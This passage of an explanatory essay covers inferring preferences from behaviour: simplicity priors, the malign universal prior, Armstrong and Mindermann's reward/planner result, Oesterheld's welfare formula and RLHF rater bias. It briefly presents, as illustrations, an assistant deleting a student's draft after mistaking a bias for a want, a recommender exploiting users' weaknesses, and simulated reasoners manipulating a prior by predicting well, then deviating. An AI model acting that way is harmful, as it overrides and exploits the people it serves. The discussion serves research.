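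Neth adds that the reply fails in practice, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every string. We would have to use a computable approximation to the prior, and two approximations need not converge. The proof uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, we can build an infinite sequence of binary digits by always choosing the digit that the prior makes less likely given the digits so far, with a fixed choice for ties. A program can generate this sequence, but the prior gives each successive digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of 0. Different approximations can give probability 0 to different sequences, and shared evidence may then push them further apart.

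### Why trust simplicity?

One good argument for using the Solomonoff prior in prediction doesn't assume that the world is simple. It relies on a bound given in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). If one of the hypotheses a Bayesian predictor considers is true and deterministic, and has a prior of w, then the probabilities the predictor gives to things that turn out not to happen add up to at most ln(1/w) over all future time. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 2^−20, or about one in a million, the total would be at most 13.9, the equivalent of about 14 confident mistakes.

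The bound applies only if there is a true hypothesis and a series of predictions that can be wrong. If there are no true intentions, there is no w to put into the formula and no error for the bound to limit. We could apply the bound to predictions of what Nina will do next, but it would limit only the error in those predictions.

Some economists doubt Occam's razor even in science. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They contrast this belief with an argument by Sterkenburg, who justifies simplicity in machine learning as a means to an end, without assuming that the best hypothesis is simple. That argument doesn't obviously apply here either, because Oesterheld's formula is already given the whole structure and its history,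 leaving nothing to predict.

I think a better defence would make simplicity part of what it means to have a goal. Dennett holds that an interpretation is good if it captures a real pattern, and a short description that accounts for a lot of behaviour captures more of a pattern than a long one that just repeats the behaviour. But then the prior is a stipulation about how much each goal counts, so it needs a moral defence. It is hard to see why a want should start with a millionth of another want's weight because it takes 20 more bits to describe.

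This matters because human wants seem to be complicated. Suppose Nina likes every beach except the one where her brother drowned, and that it takes 30 bits to single out that beach. The prior odds for this exception are then about one to a billion. But 30 bits could single out about a billion different things, and together these possible exceptions may have a good deal of weight, so the prior doesn't imply that Nina has no exceptions. The weight is spread so thinly, though, that no single exception noticeably affects the welfare sum unless the evidence points to it. The evidence probably does point to the beach, because something in Nina's brain would make her turn back at the car park. The prior is a bigger problem for wants that don't affect what she would do, and bigger still if we have to guess her mistakes along with her goals.

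### Utilities that outgrow the prior

The sum that defines a structure's welfare has infinitely many terms, and it converges only if utilities don't grow faster than probabilities shrink. Under a simplicity prior, utilities do grow faster. In Python, writing "10**100*" in front of a utility multiplies it by 10^100. These eight characters add 64 bits to the program, which lowers its prior by a factor of about 2 × 10^19, so the term becomes more than 10^80 times larger. With two more characters, "10**10**9*" multiplies the utility by a 1 followed by a billion zeros.

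The likelihood may not prevent this. If we model a person as choosing actions for their causal effects, multiplying the utilities of a goal that concerns only the past by 10^100 doesn't change that goal's likelihood.

Peter de Blanc proved the mathematical result behind this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), for an agent that has one utility function and is uncertain about its environment. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints on a given input. No computable function stays above B(n) forever, because we could use such a function to write a program that prints a number larger than the function allows. De Blanc uses this to show that infinitely many environments have a utility whose absolute value exceeds 1 divided by their probability. Infinitely many terms of the expected utility therefore have an absolute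 value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act over many steps. If such an agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, and the agent has no way to choose between policies.

Oesterheld's sum runs over utility functions instead of environments, which makes convergence harder to guarantee. Even if every function is bounded, the sum can fail to converge if they have no common bound. He suggests comparing two infinite totals by subtracting one from the other term by term, which can work if most of the terms cancel. Here they don't, because for any two different histories, some functions favour the first by an enormous amount and others favour the second by as much.

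De Blanc considers restricting the hypotheses or using an uncomputable utility function, but thinks the simplest remedy may be to bound utility. Oesterheld mentions the interval from 0 to 1 as especially suitable. With that bound, a structure's welfare is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it always exists and lies between 0 and 1. The total over infinitely many structures and time steps can still be infinite.

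If utility is bounded, someone who would always like one more good year can't value every year equally. If n good years are worth 1 − 2^(−n), the twentieth adds less than a millionth. Under other functions the value of an extra year shrinks more slowly, but it still has to approach zero. Scaling everyone's utilities to the same interval also determines how to compare utilities between people, and that choice needs its own defence.

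The bound also limits what we can learn from a structure. If V, the value that the chooser expects from a structure, lies between 0 and 1, then at β = 1 the chooser picks any given structure at most e times as often as an indifferent chooser would. A goal that is 20 bits longer than indifference therefore can't become as probable as indifference, however well the structure serves it. That would require a β of at least about 14. A low β keeps the posterior close to the prior, but raising it lets goals tailored to the structure regain their advantage.

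### Reasoners inside the prior

The Solomonoff prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have substantial weight. Xu, following an argument by Paul Christiano, thinks this lets the inhabitants of such universes influence the prior. He estimates that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life, and an instruction to read off one cell at intervals. Beings who evolved there might work out that someone elsewhere was using the prior. They could make the cell reproduce what that person observes, so that their program gains weight for predicting well, and then change the output just before an important decision. Xu estimates that it takes at least a million bytes to specify the situation of someone who makes an important decision with the prior, so another 16 bytes,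 or even 1,000, would add little.

In the welfare formula, the program would calculate a utility by consulting the simulated beings. They could assign high utility to histories that contain Ann as she is, so that her structure fits the goal, and then rank everything else by their own preferences. Nothing would correct this interference, because a utility function makes no further predictions once we have fixed the structure, whereas a predictor that interferes loses weight as soon as its prediction turns out wrong.

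In reply, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argues that the beings would need a simple world in which intelligent life evolves quickly, a strong desire to influence other universes, and a great deal of computing power. It concludes that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, partly because simulators get less weight as time passes without any interference. That reason doesn't carry over to utility functions. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the beings live inside computable programs and the prior is uncomputable, so they can't strictly use it themselves or simulate anyone who does. They might still reason about it approximately. Xu answers the further objection that beings with different aims might cancel each other out by arguing that a single simple universe could have most of the influence.

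A more practical reply is to limit how long the programs may run. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes this and notes that a version of the error bound survives. Another objects that a time limit would usually exclude our universe from the hypotheses, since simulating it takes so much computation. That is a serious loss for a theory of physics, but it looks like an advantage for utility functions, because a utility function receives the history as its input and doesn't need to simulate it. The limit would also remove the goals that specify Ann's body by running the universe from its beginning. However, the exact limit would be another free choice.

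### A prior taken from other people

Alternatively, we can estimate the prior from what other people want. Stanley and colleagues model an observer who initially treats a stranger as a random draw from the population. Each feature of the stranger's utility function, such as the weight on other people's payoffs, has a bell-shaped prior, which the observer updates after each observed choice. This approach doesn't require choosing a description language, and we can test the prior on new people.

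It also corrects intuition. Participants in the study expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but Stanley and colleagues found the opposite when they estimated preferences from actual choices. They also found that antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates had suggested.

A population prior disadvantages people with unusual wants. Suppose that the average weight people put on a stranger's payoff is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Erik's choices alone suggest a weight of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.2. If the population weights and the errors are both bell-shaped, the best estimate is halfway between, at 0.5. With four times as many choices, the standard error halves and the estimate rises to 0.74. For someone whose choices suggest exactly 0.1, the estimate is right from the start. Erik's estimate improves with evidence, but it would not if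 the model had no term for what he cares about or if its bounds excluded his preferences. Stanley and colleagues note that a model with a fixed weight on a person's own payoff can't detect someone who prefers to lose.

When someone's behaviour doesn't reveal a want, data on other people helps only if they live in different circumstances. If 70% of travellers with a direct coach to each place choose the beach, we could give Nina a 70% chance of preferring it, but only by assuming that she resembles those travellers. Dominitz and Manski criticise survey statisticians for a similar assumption, that people who didn't report their incomes resemble those who did. More answers from the same kind of respondent don't make the assumption any safer. Dominitz and Manski recommend weaker assumptions that yield a range of estimates. If we assume only that Nina's chance of preferring the beach is within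 20 points of the travellers' 70%, her expected welfare there, on a scale from 0 to 10, is between 5 and 9.

For non-humans, it is unclear which population to use. We could observe many dogs and estimate what dogs typically want, given a model of how dogs choose. But a gun in the Game of Life is not a random draw from any group whose wants we know, and terms such as envy or guilt don't apply to it. To count the goals of similar patterns, we would already need to have attributed goals to them. We could use population estimates for humans and simplicity for everything else. The share of weight that goes to definite wants rather than indifference would then depend on a survey for a human and on our choice of programming language for a gun.

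## Separating what people want from their mistakes

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most of us would say the student underestimated the work. But if our behavioural model allows for impatience but not bad estimates, we might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. The example comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), an attempt to learn people's mistakes from data.

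The models of temptation and false belief that Evans and colleagues built cover only mistakes that somebody thought of in advance. To cover mistakes in general, we have to infer two unknowns at once: what a person wants, and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

π = p(R)

where R is the person's reward function, π is their policy, and p is their planner, which contains all their rationality and all their biases. We can observe only π.

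Fields already differ in how they divide π into wants and mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists model choices over time with much the same Boltzmann formula. Economists assume that every choice is optimal given factors that only the chooser can see. So when the tea drinker has coffee one morning in four, an economist would say she felt like coffee that day, while a computer scientist might say she made a mistake. Both explanations fit the data, but she would have been better off with tea only if the second is right.

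### Any want fits any behaviour

Paula orders fruit when she does her weekly shopping online, and eats cake when she goes to a party. A friend might say that she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we could replace "wants to eat healthily" with any other want and still explain what she does. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because we can choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

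In a small version of Paula's case, suppose a reward function specifies only which food is better in each of the two situations. There are then four reward functions, and there are also four policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. For any given reward function, 64 of these planners produce Paula's actual policy. If we think all planners are equally likely, her behaviour has a likelihood of 64/256, or 1/4, under every reward function, so the posterior over reward functions is the same as the prior.

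Watching Paula in more environments helps with the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described, but it doesn't help separate what she wants from her mistakes. The theorem already assumes that we know her whole policy, which covers what she would do in every situation.

Suppose a robot picks Paula's food once in each of the two situations, and each reward lies between −1 and 1. The robot's regret is the reward she would have got from the best choices minus the reward she gets from the robot's. At worst it is 2 per situation, or 4 in total. Always picking fruit leads to a regret of 4 under some reward function, while tossing a coin each time keeps the expected regret to at most 2 under any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a proof from Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret, so the robot has no safer option than tossing coins. This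 bound applies to the worst case and doesn't measure how often a sensible guess about Paula would be wrong.

### Simple explanations that miss the point

Results like these usually disappear if we assume that simpler hypotheses are likelier, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this one does not. They construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. In the first, Paula wants nothing and her planner simply carries out her policy. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does, and her planner is greedy, meaning it takes the option with the highest immediate reward. The third negates both parts of the second, so she gets −1 for doing what she does and her planner takes the option with the lowest immediate reward.

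The table adds the friend's explanation and its double negation. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, so −p(−R) = p(R).

| Explanation | Reward when shopping (fruit / cake) | Reward at a party (fruit / cake) | Planner | Effect on Paula if we swap her party cake for fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Best option when shopping, cake at parties regardless | +1 |
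| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Fruit when shopping, cake at parties regardless | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Best option | −1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Worst option | +1 |
| Friend's, negated | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Worst option when shopping, cake at parties regardless | −1 |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, and they disagree about whether the swap would help her.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given the simplest pair that fits Paula, a program can apply the planner to the reward function to get her policy, and then needs only a few more instructions to turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair, where c is the length of the extra instructions. This proves that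 the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair, provided that c is small in the programming language used, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann mean by a "reasonable" language.

By the same proof, (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c. In practice, the difference may be zero. In Python, "min" is as long as "max", and ">" is as long as "<". So a program in which Paula maximises a reward for food with under 10 grams of sugar can be the same length as one in which she minimises a reward for food with over 10 grams.

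NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the referees' reports under the same title. One referee objected that a constant in an earlier draft, similar to c, might be large, and asked for an upper limit. The final paper doesn't give one. The size of the constant matters for the three degenerate pairs because a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. If the friend's explanation were the shortest, the degenerate pairs could be near the minimum length and still be very improbable.

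So the argument also requires the reasonable pair to be much more complex than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable pair has to specify how large every bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include that difference, whereas in the degenerate pairs either no choice is a mistake or every choice is. They add that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and people, and even within one person after a discussion, so any particular pair also contains information about whoever did the judging. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for extracting wants from behaviour, though many people have looked for one.

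### Would the same argument defeat physics?

One reply is that these arguments would also show that a preference for simplicity can't lead us to the true laws of physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws, much as we explain behaviour by combining a reward function with a planner. Physics also has degenerate pairs. We could put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, or start from an empty void and have a law that lists everything that happens next. The laws of physics are also complicated, they contain information that a list of events lacks (about what would have happened otherwise), and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing.

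The reply also points out that the reasonable pair could still be the simplest of all. The degenerate pairs contain Paula's policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy might be to write down her real wants and her real planner and apply the planner to the wants. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer because they add something to the reasonable pair. The proofs don't rule this out, since a pair can be very complex without being more complex than the behaviour it generates.

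Defenders of the conjecture answer that physicists mostly want to predict events, and any pair that generates the right events is enough for that. Somebody who wants to help Paula needs the right R, because helping her may mean doing something she would not have done herself. These defenders also doubt that a brain contains anything as tidy as a reward function and a planner. The shortest program for Paula's behaviour might describe neurons or habits, and we would still have to decide which parts of it count as wants.

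The reply seems right about the conjecture, which remains open, but it doesn't help with the double negation. Two minus signs that cancel in a law of physics change nothing that matters to a physicist, but in Paula's case they reverse what is good for her while leaving her behaviour unchanged. A preference for simplicity isn't a reliable way to choose between R and −R, even if it would rule out the three degenerate pairs.

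### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because each concerns what counts as wanting something or acting reasonably. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*: a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and moral values matter more than tastes. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

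*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong 2020) describes how a short list might be enough. We label a few cases, such as one bias and one preference, and a learning program uses the labels to interpret psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about wanting things. Without the labels, all that text is just more behaviour, which the program can predict without treating it as evidence of what people want. Armstrong also describes a pessimistic possibility, that wants and biases use much of the same machinery in the brain. He argues that the bias in the social security experiment is formally very similar to a taste, so a program that learned from a few labels might sort new cases wrongly however intelligent it was.

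Shah and colleagues tested how well rewards can be inferred from behaviour under two weak assumptions. Their simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, and half also chose with Boltzmann noise. The method used a neural network to represent the planner, which turns rewards into actions, assuming that each person plans the same way on similar grids. One version first trained the planner on 7,000 examples with known rewards. Another had no known rewards and relied on the assumption that people are close to rational. It started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

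Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would earn if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

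The version in the last row learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it was the best at predicting their behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested it on demonstrators who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner.

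Learning the planner lowered the score because the neural network planned only approximately. For perfect demonstrators, the score was 98.1% with an exact planner and 86.9% with the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Later work has largely removed that drawback for simple tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. It also worked on simulated robot arms that reached for the wrong place, as long as the error followed a rule the network could reverse. But it needs training examples with known rewards, taken from the same kind of behaviour as the test. The experimenter sets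 the rewards in a simulation, whereas somebody would first have to say what Paula wants in many situations, and would need normative assumptions to do so.

People correct some of their mistakes as they learn what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If we know only that the viewer's average loss per film shrinks towards zero, we can do nearly as well as the viewer by assuming that the last genre they picked is their favourite, but no method is guaranteed to find out how much they like the others. If their choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known β, we can also infer how much more they like one genre than another from how often they choose each. Neither result covers mistakes that people keep making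 all their lives.

Experiments can expose certain lasting biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who learns from rewards but misperceives them. For example, a gambler might mistake a fifth of her losses for wins. On a machine that pays out half the time, she will see a win 60% of the time, so she will act exactly like a clear-sighted gambler on a machine that pays out 60% of the time. An observer who sees only her choices can't tell the difference. If she instead has confirmation bias, and dismisses losses when she already believes the machine pays well, the observer can expose it by rigging a long run of losses, because she will keep playing after a clear-sighted gambler would give up. However, this test can only distinguish between two planners that Biechy and colleagues specified in advance, not among all possible planners, because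 a person's reaction to a rigged machine is itself part of her policy.

Human judgement is another source of assumptions, and it could help developers of language models. They train these models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Boltzmann rule to infer a reward for each answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains why a systematic error by the people choosing is likely to end up in the reward. If two answers are equally good but people in a hurry pick the longer one 73% of the time, the longer answer gets 1 more unit of reward at β = 1. More data of the same kind makes that figure more precise but doesn't remove the error.

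Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that each choice reflects a bias. They then give each choice its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and so has almost no influence. In tests by Horter and colleagues, biased choices were three times as common as correct ones, and models trained with the adjustment still preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained without it. The judging model sometimes got the direction of a bias wrong, so they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to determine when to reverse its judgments. They knew which answers counted as unbiased because one of their two sets of questions came with correct answers and the other with a measure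 of how biased each answer was, but no answer key exists for choices such as whether to eat cake at parties.

We could also ask Paula what she wants. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, because their wants should affect both, while many biases affect only one. If Paula always says beforehand that she would rather not have cake, that is some evidence that eating it is a lapse. But people also say things to make a good impression, and then the bias is in what they say they approve of.

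Finally, we could look inside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house who will lose only if her opponent holds the other two tens. She matches his bet. Perhaps she wants money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing and infers from his confident manner that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain her bet. If we could read the program her brain runs, we might see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from his manner. But a brain has no labelled variables, so we would need assumptions about what its parts represent before we could read her wants from it.

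### Mistakes in the welfare formula

Harsanyi counts only informed preferences, so he would leave mistakes out of the total. He distinguishes manifest preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, from true preferences, which the person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Paula's manifest preference at parties is for cake, but her true preference may be for fruit.

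To apply this definition, we have to know which changes would improve Paula's reasoning and which would give her different wants. If she refuses cake when she is calm and takes it when she is cheerful, we have to decide which mood is suited to rational choice. Armstrong mentions a similar puzzle about a person who likes to eat when hungry. Hunger might change the person's preferences, or the person might have a constant preference for eating when hungry. We still need the normative assumptions to apply Harsanyi's definition.

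Oesterheld's formula assumes that an approximately rational chooser picked Paula's whole structure, so it treats whatever that structure reliably does as evidence of a goal. It contains no planner for Paula herself. Suppose that four brains could occupy her space, one for each combination of fruit or cake when shopping and fruit or cake at parties. Under the goal "health", each choice of fruit is worth 1. Under the goal "fruit when shopping, cake at parties", each matching choice is worth 1. With a Boltzmann chooser and β = 1, Paula's actual brain has a likelihood of 0.20 under the first goal and 0.53 under the second. At equal priors, the posterior probability that she wants cake at parties is 73%, and a friend who hid the cake would be making her worse off.

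This problem gets worse as the mistake becomes more regular. If she gives in on ten different kinds of occasion, the odds in favour of the goal that includes all ten lapses are e^10, or about 22,000 to one, which is enough to outweigh a simplicity penalty of 14 bits. Random lapses would provide much weaker evidence for such a goal, so the formula most strongly favours treating a mistake as a goal when it is the kind people would most like help with.

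Gorman and Armstrong simulated the harm such an error can do. Their recommendation system picks a daily video, and the probability that a user watches to the end depends on how well the video suits both the user's preferences and the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that used both to get videos watched succeeded 77% of the time and left users 2.4 units worse off per video than if they had done something else. A system that used only their preferences succeeded 46% of the time and left them about 3 units better off. The sizes of these effects depend on an invented scale, but the first system shows how treating whatever gets people to watch as something they want can make them worse off.

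Making the planner a second unknown and summing over all pairs of planner and reward function would not repair the formula if the friend's explanation and its double negation have equal weight. Fruit would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to Paula, and cake would also be worth 0. The same cancellation would happen for everybody, so the formula would treat people as if they wanted nothing. Holding the planner fixed as a rational chooser avoids this, and is therefore itself a normative assumption. The drawback is that the formula then counts lapses as wants.

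Her brain's internal structure might help distinguish what she wants from her mistakes, since Oesterheld's evidence includes all of that structure. But in the Boltzmann version of his likelihood, a structure matters only through how well it serves a goal. Two brains with the same effects on the world serve most goals equally well, even if one calculates from the cards and the other from the opponent's manner.

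A more promising change is to restrict which brains the chooser can pick. Suppose that no available brain can resist cake at a party, so the only options are Paula's brain and one that also orders cake when shopping. At β = 1, her brain then has a likelihood of 0.73 under both goals. Her lapse no longer helps us distinguish the goals, so a prior that favours simple goals will favour health. But some people do turn down cake at parties, so to excuse Paula, we would have to count only brains fairly similar to hers as available. Again, we can't infer from her behaviour how similar they must be.

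## Which physical systems count, and how much

Oesterheld's sum includes every finite set of cells, so it makes sense only if sets that want nothing don't affect the result. He relies on the formula to assign those sets constant utility functions. But this requires evidence that a set wants nothing, and for most sets there is no evidence either way.

### How systems without goals tip the total

In the example with four structures, C suits u1 and u2 equally well. But the prior favours u1 by 3 to 2, so C adds 0.057 in favour of h1, the history that satisfies only u1. B suits u2 very well and adds 0.373 in favour of h2, the history that satisfies only u2. It takes seven structures like C to outweigh B, because six add only 0.34 for h1 and seven add 0.40.

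These invented numbers illustrate Oesterheld's own worry that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. Setting the prior for indifference higher than 0.5 doesn't remove the problem. If we raise it to 0.99 and keep u1 and u2 at 3 to 2, each C adds only 0.0008, but B adds only 0.0088, so it takes eleven Cs to outweigh B instead of seven. Eleven are still enough however close to 1 the prior gets.

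Stronger evidence helps more, and a large structure can fit a goal far better than B does. But if utilities lie between 0 and 1, no structure can add more than 1, however clear its goal. A structure that makes no difference to either goal keeps its prior probabilities. If these are 0.99 for indifference, 0.006 for u1 and 0.004 for u2, the structure adds 0.002 for h1. 500 such structures therefore balance the clearest possible B, and a patch of ten by ten cells contains more than 10^30 structures at every time step. The total would then mostly depend on which history the prior favours.

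We could remove this bias by giving every utility function u the same prior as its exact opposite, 1 − u. In the example, u1 and u2 would each get 0.25, and C would add nothing to either side. The symmetry would have to be exact because every patch contains so many structures. But with a causal chooser, the widow's wish that her husband had lived longer would then cancel against the opposite wish, and the formula would ignore all regrets.

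### Rocks that have what they want

Symmetry also doesn't help with objects that happen to fit a simple goal. In an essay against preference utilitarianism, niplav (2023) points out that if preferences are defined purely by behaviour, every physical system has them, and a system in equilibrium seems to have satisfied them.

Oesterheld's formula gives a partial answer. A boulder staying at the bottom of a valley is poor evidence of a goal, as is an increase in entropy. But the boulder is also solid, and indifference explains its solidity as badly as it explains the salt crystal. Suppose that one arrangement of its atoms in a million holds together. A chooser who wanted the contents of the boulder's space to hold together would pick any given solid arrangement about a million times as often as an indifferent chooser would. If this goal takes 20 bits more to describe than indifference, it starts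 at odds of about one to a million, so the boulder ends up with roughly even odds between wanting to stay in one piece and wanting nothing, and quarrying it could count as making it worse off.

niplav adds that we can't escape by saying we know an agent when we see one. Evolution arguably looks enough like an agent to qualify, but we don't seem obliged to spend much of our wealth on copying and storing DNA.

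### One person, many structures

Suppose Ann is a pattern of 100 cells, and removing any three or fewer would not change what can be inferred about her goals from the rest. The formula then counts 166,751 structures inside her that carry her preferences. Under the same assumption, it counts 166,667,501 for a person of 1,000 cells, so someone ten times Ann's size would get about a thousand times her weight.

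The formula also counts every structure that contains Ann along with unrelated cells, such as those of her suitcase. In a finite world of N cells, a pattern of n cells belongs to 2^(N − n) structures, so a pattern of 20 cells belongs to 2^80 (about 10^24) times as many structures as a pattern of 100 cells. This favours small agents far more than the previous effect favours large ones, unless the larger pattern is so redundant that a random half of its cells would still reveal its goals. We could count only one structure from each overlapping group, perhaps the one with the clearest goal, but a company overlaps with its employees, and both may have goals.

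A preference also counts for more the longer someone holds it. Someone who spends thirty years wanting a grand funeral adds three times as much to the total as someone who spends ten. Many people would accept that, since a lasting wish seems to deserve more weight than a passing one. This weighting is harder to accept when people change their minds about their own past. Suppose Ben wants to spend his twenties writing poetry, and from 30 to 80 wishes that he had spent them earning money. Each utility function applies to the whole history, so the older Ben outweighs the younger one by five to one on how the younger one should live.

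Copies count separately too, because a structure's position is part of its definition. If a computer runs one mind on three processors to catch errors, the formula counts three minds. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel's theory of how an agent could reason about a universe that contains it, treats copies differently. In their main example, a selfish agent judges an outcome only by its best-off copy, so extra processors change nothing, but neither would a thousand extra copies in agony. More generally, the theory implies that extra copies can never make things worse and that the destruction of everything that matters is the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing, and a later note reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution". The best-off-copy rule concerns how one agent evaluates its own prospects. As a measure of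 welfare, adding up the copies seems better, because three people in pain is worse than one, even if they are identical.

### Infinite totals

Even with an agreed way to count each person, the sum of utilities covers infinitely many time steps and, on an infinite grid, infinitely many structures. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, most histories will have an infinite total, and no infinite total is larger than another.

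If some utilities are negative, the total can depend on the order in which we add them. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches 0.693. If we reorder it so that two negative terms follow each positive one, we get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which approaches 0.347. Oesterheld cites the Riemann series theorem, by which any series that converges only because its positive and negative terms offset each other can be reordered to reach any total. There is no obviously correct order for adding the utilities of a grid's inhabitants.

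His remedy is to compare two histories term by term. Write W(Spc, i, h) for the welfare, in history h, of whatever structure occupies the space Spc at time step i. Then h is better than h′ if

Σ_i Σ_Spc [W(Spc, i, h) − W(Spc, i, h′)] > 0

If every day is worth 0.6 in one history and 0.5 in the other, both totals are infinite, but the first is clearly better because it is worth 0.1 more every day. If the daily differences are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Oesterheld would call such histories incomparable or about equally good. He warns that the order in which the differences are added can still matter.

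The order of addition matters for the trivial agents. Suppose the grid contains infinitely many structures like C and infinitely many like B. If we add seven Cs for each B, every group contributes about 0.03 in favour of h1, and the total grows without limit. If we add six Cs for each B, every group contributes about 0.03 in favour of h2, and the total grows without limit in the other direction, even though both procedures eventually include every structure. Counting outwards from a central cell would be a more natural order, and the result would then depend on how common each kind of structure is.

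### Agents and devices

One way to reduce the weight of rocks is to add "devices" to the list of hypotheses, as Orseau and colleagues do. They use examples from Dennett. If we said a falling stone wanted to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, but a mechanical description of it would have to list a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

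With even prior odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed moves averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over the possible devices. An agent takes one of the best steps towards its goal with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε, so we don't need to know how competent the agent is. The grid with four balloons allows about 300 trillion deterministic devices.

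The method can recognise clumsy agents. One triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds were still about 98,000 to one in favour of its being an agent. The odds for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon were only about 940 to one, because its shorter trip provided less evidence. The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although one might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

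The results also depend on what kinds of agent the method allows. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the method allows agents to change their goals, the odds favour an agent by about 700 trillion to one, but if it doesn't, they favour a device by about a trillion to one.

If we gave every device a constant utility function in the welfare formula, the wall-follower would lose nearly all its weight. Noise is a harder case because the triangle that moved at random for 100 steps still had an 8% probability of being an agent, and a system that provides no evidence keeps its initial 50%. An arbitrary set of cells is usually more like noise than like a wall-follower.

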